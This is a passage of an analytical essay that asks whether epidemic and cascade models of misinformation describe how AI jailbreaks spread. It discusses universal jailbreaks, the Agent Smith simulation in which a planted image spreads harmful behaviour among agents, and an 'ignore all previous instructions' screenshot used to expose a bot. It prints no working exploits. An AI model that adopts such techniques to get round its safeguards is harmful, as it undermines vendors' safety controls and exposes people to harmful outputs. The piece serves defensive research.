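# Misinformation Cascades as a Model for the Spread of Jailbreaks and Unsafe AI Behaviour

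## What is being compared, and what would count as a good fit?

Misinformation is false or misleading content that people pass to one another, knowingly or not. For about two decades, researchers have measured how it spreads through online social networks, alongside news, jokes and gossip. They have also built mathematical models of its spread, many of them adapted from the study of epidemics. Since the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, people have used the same networks to share jailbreaks, which are texts that get an AI chatbot to answer questions it would normally refuse. They also post the chatbots' responses. If jailbreaks spread the way misinformation does, AI companies could use this research to get a rough idea of what to expect.

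### People, ties and cascades

In these models, a social network is a set of people and the ties between them. A tie can be a friendship, a shared office or a "follow" on a social media site. Some ties run only one way, as when fans see a singer's posts but the singer doesn't see theirs.

Suppose Ana posts a recipe, her cousin Ben cooks it and posts it again, and two of Ben's colleagues copy it from him. These four people form a cascade, a chain in which everyone after the first person got the item from someone earlier. The first person, here Ana, is the seed. A chain of two people is also a cascade, although *Cascading Behavior in Large Blog Graphs* (2007), an early study of links between blogs, reserves the word for ideas that become "widely adopted". One item can have several seeds. *Social Contagion* (2012), which follows news stories on Twitter and on Digg, a site where users voted for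 links, treats each independent originator as the start of a separate cascade. If a stranger finds Ana's recipe in a newspaper and posts it, the stranger starts a second cascade, even though a chart of total posts would show a single rising line.

Homophily is the tendency of similar people to be connected. Runners, for example, tend to know other runners. Homophily helps ideas and behaviour spread within a group, but it also makes influence hard to prove. If two running partners buy the same shoes in the same week, one may have persuaded the other, or both may have wanted those shoes anyway.

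A bridge tie is a connection between two groups that otherwise have few or none. For example, if a nurse's brother sings in a choir and nobody else on the nurse's ward knows any of the singers, gossip from the ward can reach the choir only through the nurse and the brother. The sociologist Granovetter (1973) defines the social distance between two people as the number of lines in the shortest path between them. If everybody on the ward knows the nurse and every singer knows the brother, no colleague is more than three steps from any singer, but there would be no path between them without the bridge.

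### Refusals, jailbreaks and agents

Chatbots run on large language models, AI programs that learn to produce text from very large amounts of it. A model's vendor, the company behind it, then trains it further to be helpful and to decline harmful requests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence for policymakers, calls training a model to decline harmful requests safety fine-tuning, or more loosely, safety training. One common method rewards the model for answers that human raters prefer. A safety-trained model will usually decline a request for bomb-making instructions, a response called a refusal. Many vendors also add filters, separate programs that check questions or answers and block some of them.

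A jailbreak is an input written to make a model give answers that its safety training or filters would otherwise block. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) divide it into an exploit, the wording that gets around the safeguards, and a payload, the forbidden question. They call a jailbreak universal if its exploit works with almost any payload. A universal jailbreak is worth sharing because strangers can reuse the text unchanged for their own questions. Piet and colleagues believe that most jailbreaks in circulation are universal, but their own sorting gives some reason for doubt. Of 2,674 prompts that an earlier collection had labelled as jailbreaks, they accepted 938, about a third, as universal. Many of the rest were long role-playing stories with one purpose.

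An agent is an AI model that takes actions with tools over many steps, sometimes alongside other agents. An agent planning a trip might search for trains, fill in the booking forms and leave the payment to a second agent. Text written by one agent can therefore reach another without a person reading it first.

### Techniques, outputs and behaviours

"The spread of jailbreaks" can refer to the spread of a technique, an output or a behaviour, and each has different senders and receivers.

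The technique is the prompt itself. People receive it by reading it on a forum such as Reddit, in a Discord chat room or on a website that collects prompts, and pass it on by reposting it, perhaps with changes. The AI model also receives the prompt whenever somebody tries it, but in an ordinary chat the model doesn't pass it on. Posting a prompt is separate from using it, and outsiders can observe only the posting. Piet and colleagues note that the traffic vendors see would be the most accurate data, but privacy restrictions make it unavailable.

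The output is the text, image or video that the model produces against its maker's rules. Once a user has obtained it, it passes from viewer to viewer like any other content, and nobody along the way needs an AI account or any knowledge of how to make it. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026) examines a board on the anonymous forum 4chan where some users ask for sexualised images of real people and others make them, so the people who ask get images without learning the technique. It also cites an estimate that users of the chatbot Grok generated 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, 23,000 of them of children. The estimate doesn't measure how many of those images were shared or how far they spread.

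The behaviour is a model's or agent's disposition to act unsafely. Here the receiver is an AI model, and often the sender is too. The behaviour may spread through a message, a shared file or training data. *Agent Smith* (Gu, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) simulated up to one million agents that chatted in random pairs and stored images from their chats. It planted one specially altered image with one agent, and after 27 to 31 rounds of chat nearly all the agents were giving harmful answers.

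Their equations keep carrying the image apart from acting on it. If *c* is the share of agents that carry the image, and *α* is the chance that a carrier behaves harmfully in a given round, then the share they count as infected is

*p* = *αc*.

If 80% of agents carry the image and *α* is one half, 40% misbehave. When *α* is small, a technique can reach nearly every agent while the behaviour stays rare.

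A single post can carry more than one of these things. *Ignore All Previous Instructions* (2026) discusses people who use jailbreaks to expose automated accounts on social media. It reproduces a widely shared but unverified screenshot of an account spreading misinformation about the war in Ukraine. In the screenshot, another user slips an instruction into the conversation, and the account's reply reveals that it is a language model. Anyone who shared such a screenshot passed on both an output and an idea of the technique behind it.

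Counts can mix the categories too. *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian, 2025) classed 36,288 of 2.2 million conversations as successful jailbreaks. A conversation qualified if the user's text and the model's both passed a threshold on an automatic toxicity score, whatever the user had intended. This is a rough count of outputs, because an exchange of insults could qualify while a politely worded answer to a dangerous question might not. It cannot show whether two users had the same prompt, let alone whether one got it from the other.

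### The appeal of the comparison

The technique most closely resembles a rumour. People copy, alter, recommend and argue about jailbreak prompts, and Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do Anything Now*, collected over a thousand of them from Reddit, Discord, prompt websites and public datasets. Rumours also circulate in several of these places.

Research on jailbreaks already uses the vocabulary of contagion, though it does not always measure spread. Gasmi, Guesmi and colleagues (2025), in *PrompTrend*, write that jailbreak techniques often "achieve viral status" among users long before anyone documents them formally, but their analysis of 198 techniques is cross-sectional and cannot trace a path from person to person. Piet and colleagues use "viral" to mean the day a prompt's net votes on one website peaked. Gu and colleagues coined "infectious jailbreak" and do apply epidemic equations,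 but to simulated agents. *Catching the Infection Before It Spreads* (2026) continues this line of work, also with agents that chat in pairs, some of which recover on their own.

No published study appears to have fitted a cascade model to people sharing jailbreaks. In July 2025, Creo and colleagues called the question of how jailbreaks originate and evolve in practice "largely unexplored".

The nearest attempt is a simulation by Piet and colleagues, who wanted realistic data for testing jailbreak detectors. They extracted 76 distinct exploits from 188 archived snapshots of JailbreakChat, a site where users voted prompts up or down. They assumed that novices choose a prompt with probability proportional to its net votes, while experienced users choose in proportion to how fast those votes are rising.

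Suppose three prompts have 60, 30 and 10 net votes and are gaining 5, 0 and 20 votes a day. Novices pick them with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and experienced users with probabilities 0.2, 0 and 0.8. The simulation gives each kind of user half the draws, so the overall shares are 0.4, 0.15 and 0.45. The third prompt has the largest share even though it has the fewest votes.

This is a sensible way to imitate changing fashions, but it contains no network through which people pass prompts to one another. Piet and colleagues also treat each prompt's peak day as its first appearance and discard the votes before it. That does little harm in a detector test, but it removes the period of growth, which matters most for studying cascades.

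Any test of the comparison is therefore indirect for now. It has to check the predictions of cascade models against what researchers have observed while studying jailbreaks for other purposes.

### Five predictions to test

A rising number of posts would be weak evidence of a cascade, because users who all consult the same ranked website could produce the same rise without influencing each other. *A data-driven analysis to question epidemic models for citation cascades* (2013) makes a similar objection about blogs, arguing that epidemic models assume information travels only through the network, when bloggers also read newspapers and much else. The disease analogy is also open to doubt for online information in general. *Information is not a Virus, and Other Consequences of Human Cognitive Limits* (2016) reviews evidence that most information online fails to spread widely, and relates how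 far it spreads to the limits of people's attention.

So a cascade model earns its place only where it gets something right that a popularity ranking would miss. To be of use to a vendor or a platform, it should predict five things:

1. How large outbreaks get. An average is not enough, because the harm may come from a rare large outbreak among hundreds that die after one or two people. For jailbreaks there is also a choice of what to count, since posts, accounts and actual uses could give very different sizes.

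2. Who drives them. The work may fall to accounts with big audiences, to a few persistent enthusiasts, or to a crowd of people who each post once. A platform that wants to watch the right accounts needs to know which.

3. Whether one exposure is enough. Most people will repeat a piece of gossip after hearing it once, but many would join a protest only after several friends had. It is not obvious in advance which of these trying a jailbreak resembles.

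4. How spread crosses between groups and platforms. The model should indicate whether a few bridge ties are sufficient and roughly how long a crossing takes. One person who belongs to both a closed Discord server and a public forum may be all that a prompt needs.

5. Which interventions work. Cascade models point towards measures such as slowing down reposts or removing well-connected accounts. A model could do well on size, drivers, exposure and crossings and still give bad advice here, because a vendor can change the AI system itself and disable a jailbreak for every user at once. Nobody can do that to a rumour.

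## How do cascade models say that something spreads?

Most cascade models use one of two rules for when a person adopts something, which means taking it up in a way that can influence others, such as reposting a rumour. Under the first rule, each neighbour (anyone the person has a tie to) who has adopted gets a separate chance to persuade the person. Under the second, the person adopts once enough neighbours have. The choice of rule can determine whether something can spread between two groups connected by a single tie.

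### One chance per neighbour

The first rule gives the independent-cascade model. Kempe, Kleinberg and Tardos (2003), in *Maximizing the Spread of Influence through a Social Network*, used it to work out which customers should get free samples if a company wants word of mouth to do the rest. It runs in rounds:

1. A few people, the seeds, have already adopted.
2. In each round, everyone who adopted in the round before gets one try at each neighbour who has not. A try succeeds with probability *p*, whatever has happened so far.
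3. The people won over make their own tries in the next round. Nobody gets a second try at the same neighbour.
4. The cascade ends when a round brings in nobody new.

The probability can differ from tie to tie, since a sister may be more persuasive than a colleague, but the simplest version uses the same *p* for every tie.

Suppose *n* of a person's neighbours have adopted. Each of them fails with probability 1 − *p*, so all of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, and the chance that at least one succeeds is

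1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

With *p* = 0.3, the chance is 0.3 for one neighbour, 0.51 for two and about 0.66 for three. Each extra neighbour adds less than the one before.

Kempe and colleagues also give an equivalent description of the process. Each try works like the flip of a weighted coin, and flipping the coins for all the ties before the start doesn't change the process. After removing every tie whose coin came up tails, the people who adopt are exactly those connected to a seed by a path of remaining ties. How far something spreads therefore depends on how well the remaining ties connect the network, and one such tie is enough to join two groups.

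### Waiting for enough others

The second rule gives the threshold model. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) starts with the example of riots. The risk of arrest falls as a crowd grows, so a cautious person might join a large riot but never a small one. A person's threshold is the number or share of others who must act before that person does, and Granovetter places it at the point where the benefits of joining begin to exceed the drawbacks. The model also applies to strikes, to walking out of a dull lecture, and to rumours, which some people repeat only after hearing them from more than one source.

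Granovetter imagines 100 people in a square. One has a threshold of 0 and will riot alone, one has a threshold of 1 and will join once one other person is rioting, and so on up to 99. The first person breaks a window, the second joins in, that brings in the third, and eventually all 100 are rioting. If the person with a threshold of 1 is replaced by someone with a threshold of 2, the first person still breaks a window, but nobody joins in.

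In general, let *r* be the share of the crowd that is rioting now, and *F*(*x*) the share whose threshold is *x* or lower. The share rioting in the next round is *F*(*r*), and growth stops once *F*(*r*) = *r*. Granovetter applied this to crowds of 100 whose thresholds followed a bell curve with an average of 25. At most about six people ended up rioting as long as the thresholds stayed fairly close to the average. When their standard deviation, a measure of how widely they vary, passed about 12.2, the number jumped to nearly 100, even though the average threshold was still 25.

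Chance matters just as much. If crowds of 100 form at random from a city where every threshold from 0% to 99% is equally common, just over half of them will produce either no rioters or one. The rest can produce much larger riots. An observer could easily attribute the difference to the occasion or the people, when it came from who happened to turn up. This makes it harder to forecast outbreaks from past ones.

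Granovetter's basic version lets everybody see everybody else. In a network, people count only their own neighbours.

### The two rules on four people

Suppose B and C have adopted. D has ties to both of them, and E has a tie only to D.

Under the independent-cascade model with *p* = 0.3, D adopts with probability 1 − 0.7² = 0.51. E adopts only if D does and D's try then succeeds, which has probability 0.51 × 0.3 = 0.153.

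If adoption instead requires two neighbours who have already adopted, D always adopts. E never does, however enthusiastic D is, because E has only one neighbour.

The answer for E depends on counting adopting neighbours by number rather than by share. If the threshold is half of one's neighbours, D adopts, with two out of three, and so does E, with one out of one. *Complex Contagions and the Weakness of Long Ties* (Centola and Macy, 2007) explains the difference in terms of the influence of people who have not adopted. Counting by share suits cases where non-adopters discourage adoption. For example, if the behaviour is not littering, neighbours who litter weaken one's resolve. Counting by number suits an urban legend, whose credibility may depend on how many people have told it, regardless of how many never mentioned it.

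Centola and Macy call a contagion simple if contact with one adopter can be enough to spread it, and complex if it takes contact with two or more. Repeated messages from the same adopter count as one source. If D sends E the same message ten times, and each message works with probability 0.3, a simple contagion will spread to E with probability 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 0.97. A complex contagion won't, because all ten messages came from D.

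They offer several reasons why people might wait for a second source. Joining a strike is safer and more useful once others have joined. Doctors in one classic study were reluctant to use a new drug until they saw colleagues using it. A daring haircut is easier to wear when friends have one too, and people in a crowd get more excited when those around them are excited. The doctors' reason was credibility, which could well matter for a jailbreak prompt too, since the prompt might not work.

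### When spread sustains itself

The reproduction number, *R*, is the average number of further adopters that one adopter produces. Suppose each adopter has three neighbours who have not yet had a chance to adopt, and each neighbour adopts with probability *p*. If *p* = 0.3, *R* is 3 × 0.3 = 0.9. One seed leads on average to 0.9 adopters in the next round, 0.81 in the one after, and so on, for a total of 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 people including the seed. If *p* = 0.2, *R* is 0.6 and the average total is 2.5. Every cascade eventually dies out when *R* is below 1, but when *R* is above 1 a cascade can keep growing until it runs short of new people.

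A cascade can die out even when *R* is above 1. When *p* = 0.5, for example, *R* is 1.5, but one seed in eight convinces nobody, and about 24% of cascades die out early by chance. The others grow very large, so few cascades are close to the average size.

People also differ in how many neighbours they have, which makes *R* higher than the average number of neighbours would suggest. Suppose half the people in a network have one neighbour and half have five, for an average of three. A randomly chosen tie leads to someone with five neighbours five times out of six, because such people have more ties. That person has four others to pass things to. The average number of onward ties is therefore 5/6 × 4, or about 3.3, whereas subtracting one from the average of three would give only 2. With *p* = 0.35, *R* is about 1.2 rather than 0.7.

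Kempe and colleagues simulated cascades on a network of 10,748 physicists, linked by co-authorship, and found that the spread depended heavily on *p*. At 1%, each seed brought in about three others on average, while at 10% a single well-chosen seed reached nearly a quarter of the network. At that higher probability, adding more well-connected seeds achieved almost nothing, because the first had usually reached them already, and past about a dozen seeds, picking people at random worked better. A platform that watches only its biggest accounts could have the same redundancy.

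Watts (2002), in *A simple model of global cascades on random networks*, derived the matching condition for threshold models. A cascade that starts from a tiny seed can take over a sizeable share of a very large network only if

Σₖ *k*(*k* − 1) *ρₖ sₖ* > *z*.

Here

- *k* is a number of neighbours, and Σₖ means adding up over every possible *k*;
- *sₖ* is the share of people who have *k* neighbours (Watts writes *pₖ*, which would be easy to confuse with *p* above);
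- *ρₖ* is the share of those people whom a single adopting neighbour is enough to convince;
- *z* is the average number of neighbours.

Dividing both sides by *z* turns the left side into a reproduction number, which must exceed 1. A random tie leads to a person with *k* neighbours with probability *ksₖ*/*z*, as in the network of ones and fives. That person has probability *ρₖ* of needing only one adopting neighbour to be convinced, and has *k* − 1 other ties through which to spread the behaviour. If everyone has exactly four neighbours, the left side of the original condition is 12*ρ* and *z* is 4, so a large cascade is possible only if more than a third of people need just one adopting neighbour.

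Watts defines a person's threshold as the share of their neighbours who must adopt before they do. If everyone's threshold is 18%, one adopter can convince a person with five neighbours (20%) but not a person with six (about 17%). Adding ties therefore helps cascades at first because it connects the network, but later hinders them because each person becomes harder to convince. In simulations on random networks of 10,000 people with this threshold, large cascades occurred only when the average number of neighbours was between about one and six.

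At the sparse end of that range, cascades come in all sizes, and the best-connected people are far more likely than average to set off a large one. At the dense end, nearly every cascade stays tiny. Very rarely, as happened once in one set of 1,000 trials, a cascade reaches almost everybody from a seed that looked like all the others. Well-connected people have no special role there, and Watts notes that such a system would usually look stable. The easily convinced people around a seed often matter more than the seed itself, and a large cascade needs many of them, connected to one another.

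The condition assumes a random network, in which two friends of the same person seldom know each other. Almost nobody near the seed has two adopting neighbours, so early growth depends on people who need only one adopting neighbour to adopt. In real networks, a person's friends tend to know each other, which can change the outcome for complex contagion.

### Narrow and wide bridges

Granovetter (1973), in *The Strength of Weak Ties*, argued that acquaintances matter more than close friends for spreading things across a society. If Adam and Betty are close, and Betty and Charlie are close, then Adam and Charlie probably know each other, and all three tend to hear the same things. An acquaintance is more likely to belong to a different circle. The argument fits the independent-cascade model well. In the four-person example, the tie between D and E could be the only link between two large groups,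 and with *p* = 0.3, something would spread across it three times in ten.

Granovetter applied this to "whatever is to be diffused", and Centola and Macy object to the "whatever". They place people in a ring, each with ties to the two nearest people on either side. For a simple contagion, one long tie across the ring creates a shortcut. At a threshold of two, a shortcut takes three ties. Two of them must end at the same person, who then adopts. The third goes to that person's neighbour, who now has one adopting neighbour nearby and one across the ring. For a threshold of *a*, the number of ties needed on such a ring is

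*a*(*a* + 1)/2,

which is 1, 3 and 6 for thresholds of one, two and three. Centola and Macy call this number the width of the bridge.

Adding long ties can also hinder a complex contagion, because Centola and Macy keep the number of ties constant by removing a short tie for each long one they create. On this ring, the bridges between neighbouring groups are exactly three ties wide, so at a threshold of two, each removal leaves a gap that the contagion can't cross. Three random ties will almost never land close enough together to form a new bridge. If each person has more neighbours, some ties are spare, and moderate rewiring can help even a complex contagion. Too much rewiring stops it altogether, whereas a simple contagion can spread over a connected network in which every tie is random.

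A later chapter, *Complex contagions* (2022), adds that wide bridges usually consist of strong ties, because close friends cluster together. It gives this as a reason why innovations from farm equipment to Twitter membership have often spread between neighbouring places instead of jumping to distant ones.

One person who belongs to two groups can therefore spread a jailbreak from one to the other only if trying it works like a simple contagion. If people wait for a second source, that person may post it repeatedly without persuading anyone to try it.

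### Centola's experiment

*The Spread of Behavior in an Online Social Network Experiment* (Centola, 2010) tested the two accounts on real people in networks that Centola built. Centola recruited 1,528 participants from health websites into an online community and gave each six or eight anonymous "health buddies". Participants could not contact their buddies or choose new ones.

Centola randomly assigned each participant to a clustered or a random network. In the clustered networks, a person's buddies were often each other's buddies. In the random networks, everyone had the same number of buddies, but the ties were scattered across the whole network. The behaviour was signing up for a health forum that nobody outside the study could find. One randomly chosen seed in each network sent the first invitations, and whenever someone signed up, each of their buddies got a message. Centola ran six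 pairs of networks for three weeks, with 98 to 144 people in each network.

On average the behaviour reached 53.77% of the people in the clustered networks and 38.26% in the random ones, and it spread more than four times as fast in the clustered networks. A second message made people significantly more likely to sign up, and a third had a smaller effect. People who joined after two messages were also more committed. More than 30% of them came back to the forum, compared with fewer than 15% of those who joined after one.

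The effect of the second message would not by itself rule out simple contagion, because under the independent-cascade model two adopting neighbours also convince more people than one does. The comparison between networks is much better evidence against simple contagion. A simple contagion should have spread better in the random networks, because friends in a clustered network keep telling each other what they already know.

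But a strict threshold of two does not fit either. Each network had a single seed, whose buddies could have received only one message at first, so some people must have signed up after hearing from one buddy for registration to spread at all. Registering for a website is also easy. Centola expects people to need more reinforcement for something hard, like starting a diet. By the same reasoning, a copied prompt, which takes seconds to try, might be closer to simple contagion.

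### What a few easy adopters change

People who sometimes act after one contact are the basis of the main reply to Centola and Macy. Eckles, Mossel and colleagues (2018), in *Long ties accelerate noisy threshold-based contagions*, keep a threshold of two but let someone with one adopting neighbour adopt anyway with a small probability, *q*, in each round. The three rules compare like this:

| Adopting neighbours | Independent cascade, *p* = 0.3 | Strict threshold of two | Noisy threshold, *q* = 0.05 |
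|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.51 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.66 | 1 | 1 |

On the ring with two neighbours on each side, a contagion with a strict threshold of two takes *n*/2 rounds to spread from two adjacent people to all *n*. Eckles and colleagues replace everybody's ties to their second-nearest neighbours with random long ties. Without noise, the contagion could then stall, but they prove that with noise the time to reach everyone grows roughly as √*n*/*q*. In a large network, this is shorter than *n*/2 provided *q* is large compared with 1/√*n*, which is one in a thousand for a million people. In simulations with 1,000 people, the contagion spread faster with long ties once *q* passed about 0.0074.

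Wide bridges still matter in this account, but they form by chance. Adoption spreads slowly along the ring, with an occasional easy adopter carrying it across gaps, until a long stretch of adopters has many long ties. Eventually two of these ties lead to the same distant person, who adopts and starts a new stretch there. When Eckles and colleagues allowed easy adoption only between next-door neighbours on the ring, rewiring a few ties slowed the spread, as Centola and Macy would predict, but rewiring many sped it up again.

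They also ran simulations on maps of real social networks, from villages in China, India and Uganda and from US colleges on Facebook. With *q* at 5%, moving a random 10% of the ties shortened the time to reach 90% of people in all five sets of networks. Spread was also faster when ties were added at random than when they were added between people who already had a friend in common. In the Chinese villages, adding 10% more ties at random sped up the spread more than adding 25% more between people with a common friend.

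These are simulations of a rule, while Centola observed what people did. The rule also favours long ties by giving a person with a single adopting neighbour a new chance to adopt in every round, whereas Centola's participants got one message per buddy. At 5% a round, that person is more likely than not to have adopted after 14 rounds. Long ties still helped when Eckles and colleagues let adopters fall silent, so repetition is not the whole explanation. The disagreement is about how often one source is enough to make someone adopt and how long that source keeps its influence. A jailbreak pinned at the top of a forum keeps influencing readers for weeks, while a message in a busy chat room may be gone in minutes.

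### Why adoption data seldom settle it

Records of who adopted and when are the obvious place to look for which rule people follow. The total number of adopters over time is little help because, as Centola and Macy note, both kinds of contagion often produce the same S-shaped curve, slow at first, then steep, then flat.

It is better to know how many of each person's neighbours had already adopted when that person did, but a result proved by Kempe and colleagues limits what researchers can learn from these counts. Suppose people like D have fixed thresholds that researchers cannot see. For 30% of them one neighbour is enough, another 21% need two, another 14.7% need three, and so on. Then 30% will adopt after one neighbour and 51% after two, exactly as in the independent-cascade model with *p* = 0.3. Kempe and colleagues show that any cascade model can be translated into a threshold model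 with random thresholds, and back again, as long as the order in which neighbours try makes no difference. So researchers cannot tell from the counts alone whether each neighbour's attempt succeeds by chance or people have fixed thresholds that differ from person to person.

The counts can still show whether a second neighbour adds more than the simple formula predicts, but a surplus may be misleading. For example, spread could be purely simple in two forums, with *p* = 0.1 in one and 0.6 in the other. Adopters accumulate quickly in the second forum, so most people with several adopting neighbours will be there. It might account for 10% of the people with one adopting neighbour and 50% of those with two. Across both forums, about 15% of people would then adopt after one neighbour and about 52% after two. From the pooled 15%, the simple formula predicts only 28% after two, so an analyst who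 didn't know about the two forums would conclude that people need reinforcement. Homophily can have a similar effect, because people with many adopting friends may already have wanted the thing.

Researchers have recently tried to infer the type of contagion from the pattern of spread. *Distinguishing simple and complex contagion processes on networks* (2023) presents a method for classifying a single observed cascade as simple, threshold-based or driven by groups, using correlations that differ between the three. The position of early adopters is one possible clue. People at the centre of a network usually hear of things first, but under complex contagion they may be among the last to adopt, according to *Analysing the Social Spread of Behaviour* (2020). *Extended Persistent Homology Distinguishes Simple and Complex Contagions with High Accuracy* (2025) instead uses a branch of mathematics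 that describes the pieces and loops in a shape.

*Distinguishing mechanisms of social contagion from local network view* (2024) considers each person separately, using only what is visible around them. It also allows for spontaneous adoption, where someone picks something up without any neighbour's influence, perhaps from a newspaper. It cautions that likelihood-based methods, which look for the rule that makes the data most probable, may fail if the real process is not one of those they assume.

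The rule for adoption may well vary, because the same person can follow both simple and complex contagion. *Competition between simple and complex contagion on temporal networks* (2024) describes someone who might adopt after one conversation with a close friend, or after hearing repeatedly from distant acquaintances. Where some people adopt easily and others need reinforcement, the easy adoptions come first and set off the rest. A researcher with data from only the first few days could therefore find a simple contagion, while a researcher with data from the whole period could find something else.

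Methods like these require data on who had ties to whom and when each person adopted. It also helps to know who saw the thing and ignored it. For jailbreak prompts, that would mean tracking people who read a post but never wrote one.

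## What have studies of real misinformation cascades found?

Twitter (now X) and Facebook have given researchers records of what millions of people shared. The best-known result is that false stories spread further and faster than true ones, though later studies have considerably narrowed its scope.

### True and false stories on Twitter

Vosoughi, Roy and Aral (2018), in *The spread of true and false news online*, examined about 126,000 Twitter cascades from 2006 to 2017, involving about 3 million people. They looked for replies that linked to one of six fact-checking sites, such as Snopes, which investigate popular claims and publish a verdict. They traced each reply to the tweet it answered, then collected all the retweets (reposts) of that tweet. The six sites agreed on 95 to 98% of their verdicts.

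False stories spread more than true ones on every measure. True stories rarely reached more than 1,000 people, while the top 1% of false cascades reached between 1,000 and 100,000. True stories also took about six times as long as false ones to reach 1,500 people. No true cascade was more than 10 steps deep, counting from the seed to the most distant person, while the deepest false ones exceeded 19.

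Vosoughi and colleagues favour novelty as the explanation for the gap, though they stop short of saying that it causes people to retweet. They compared rumours with the tweets that about 5,000 users could have seen in the previous 60 days, and false rumours were less like those tweets than true rumours were. Replies to false rumours also expressed more surprise. Popular accounts don't explain the gap, because the people who spread false stories tended to have fewer followers. After allowing for the original poster's followers, activity and account age, Vosoughi and colleagues estimated that people were 70% more likely to retweet a false story than a true one. Bots don't explain the gap either, since they sped up true and false stories about equally.

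The sample includes a true story only if a fact-checker thought it worth checking, so it leaves out routine news such as most football results. Vosoughi and colleagues therefore had three students judge a second set of 13,240 cascades that no fact-checking site had covered, and false stories still spread further. This supports the finding, but the second set doesn't represent ordinary news either, because it was selected by an algorithm built to detect rumours.

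In *Comparing information diffusion mechanisms by matching on cascade size*, Juul and Ugander (2021) reanalysed the same data to account for cascade size, since larger cascades are normally deeper and broader whatever they are about. When they compared true and false cascades of equal size, the differences in shape almost entirely disappeared. Ugander explains in Stanford Engineering's *How do you beat fake news?* that a false story is more likely than a true one to reach 100 people, but that stories of both kinds that reach 100 people spread in much the same way.

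Even when two items spread by the same rule, a modest difference in how readily people pass them on can produce a large difference in depth. If each adopter has three neighbours left to persuade, raising the chance of persuading each one from 0.2 to 0.3 raises *R*, the expected number of new adopters per adopter, from 0.6 to 0.9. The expected number of people reached ten steps from the seed is *R*¹⁰, which rises nearly sixtyfold, from about 0.006 to about 0.35.

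Some differences between true and false rumours may remain after correcting for cascade size. *Mechanisms of True and False Rumor Sharing in Social Media* (2022) analyses individual retweets instead of whole cascades. With cascade size held constant, false rumours still drew more retweets, and their advantage grew with depth but shrank as the cascade aged. If this is right, the chance of a retweet changes as a cascade spreads, whereas the simplest independent-cascade model keeps it fixed.

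The size advantage of false content also depends on what it is compared with. *The spread of low-credibility content by social bots* compares articles from unreliable sites with articles by fact-checkers. The two groups had almost the same distribution of popularity, and most of the unreliable articles went unnoticed.

### Broadcasts and long chains

If a singer's fans all repost the same tweet directly from the singer, the result is a broadcast. The tweet could reach just as many people by passing from friend to friend, which is closer to what "going viral" suggests. Goel, Anderson and colleagues (2016), in *The Structural Virality of Online Diffusion*, measure where a cascade falls between the two. Their measure, structural virality, is the average distance between all pairs of people in the cascade:

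*v* = [1 / *n*(*n* − 1)] Σᵢ Σⱼ *dᵢⱼ*.

Here *n* is the number of people, and *dᵢⱼ* is the number of steps between persons *i* and *j* along the cascade.

When one seed broadcasts to 100 people, nearly every pair is two steps apart, connected through the seed, and *v* is 1.98. It stays below 2 however many people the broadcast reaches. If the same 101 people pass the item along in a single line, *v* is 34. Depth alone is a poorer measure, because one long chain at the edge of a huge broadcast makes the whole cascade deep.

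Goel and colleagues studied about a billion Twitter cascades, each starting with a link to a popular news, video, picture or petition site tweeted between July 2011 and June 2012. The average size was 1.3 people, so ten original posts led to about three reposts. Only one cascade in 4,000 reached 100 people, and one in 100,000 reached 1,000. *The Structure of Online Diffusion Networks* (Goldstein, Watts and Goel, 2012) had found very similar patterns in seven online settings, including games and communication platforms.

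The 219,855 cascades that reached 100 people took almost every form between the two extremes. For pictures and videos, the median structural virality was below 3 even among cascades with 10,000 reposts or more, so most of the largest were close to pure broadcasts. Petitions had a median between 7 and 8. Goel and colleagues suspect that celebrities with tens of millions of followers prefer to post pictures, and that fewer such accounts shared petitions. When Juul and Ugander compared cascades of equal size, the differences between the four kinds of content remained, unlike those between true and false news.

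Larger cascades were hardly more viral in structure than smaller ones. The correlation between size and structural virality was 0.2 for news and about zero for pictures and videos. The size of an item's largest single broadcast came closest to consistently predicting how popular the item became.

Goel and colleagues also tested whether a simple contagion could produce these patterns. They simulated a close relative of the independent-cascade model on networks of 25 million people, about a billion times for each setting. On networks with random ties, where nobody had vastly more neighbours than anyone else, cascade sizes clustered tightly around the average. Making some items much more infectious than others produced the rare, very large cascades, but these were always long chains, so size and structural virality rose together. The model fit best when every item had the same probability of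 spreading from one person to the next and a few accounts had enormous audiences. This version reproduced many features of the real cascades, though not their full variety of shapes.

These shapes are partly guesswork. Twitter credits each retweet to the original poster, even if the retweeter saw it through somebody else. Goel and colleagues assumed that each person had copied the most recent poster among the accounts they followed, and estimate that they identified the right source about 95% of the time. Researchers are most interested in large cascades, but *Information diffusion assumptions can distort our understanding of social network dynamics* (2024) warns that the potential for error grows with the size of the cascade.

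### False posts on Facebook

In *The Diffusion and Reach of (Mis)Information on Facebook*, González-Bailón, Lazer and colleagues (2024) worked with Facebook's owner, Meta, to study resharing around the 2020 US election. They used Facebook's records of which post each user clicked on to reshare. The data cover every post that US adults reshared at least once between July 2020 and February 2021, about a billion in total. Only 1.2% of the posts reached 100 reshares, but those accounted for 54.5% of all views.

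Fact-checkers had rated about 114,000 of these large cascades as false. The false cascades were deeper and had higher structural virality than other cascades of exactly the same size, which Juul and Ugander did not find on Twitter. They were also smaller, averaging 682 reshares compared with 919 for large cascades in general, and they grew more slowly, whereas Vosoughi and colleagues found that false cascades grew faster.

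The design of the site probably accounts for much of this. A Facebook user can have at most 5,000 friends, while a Page, used by celebrities and news organisations, can have any number of followers (CNN's has about 40 million). Pages started most of the large cascades, but ordinary users started 89% of the false ones, and a post without a Page's followers has to spread from friend to friend. González-Bailón and colleagues suggest that Facebook's rules contributed, since its penalties for repeated falsehoods applied to Pages and Groups but not to individual users. In their view, nothing intrinsic to misinformation makes it spread in a particular way.

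The comparison groups also differ, so both sets of findings could be correct. Vosoughi and colleagues compared false rumours on Twitter with rumours that fact-checkers had confirmed. González-Bailón and colleagues compared false posts with everything else on Facebook, including falsehoods that nobody had checked. Fact-checkers had rated only about 2,000 of the large Facebook cascades true, too few to repeat the Twitter comparison.

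### A few people do most of the sharing

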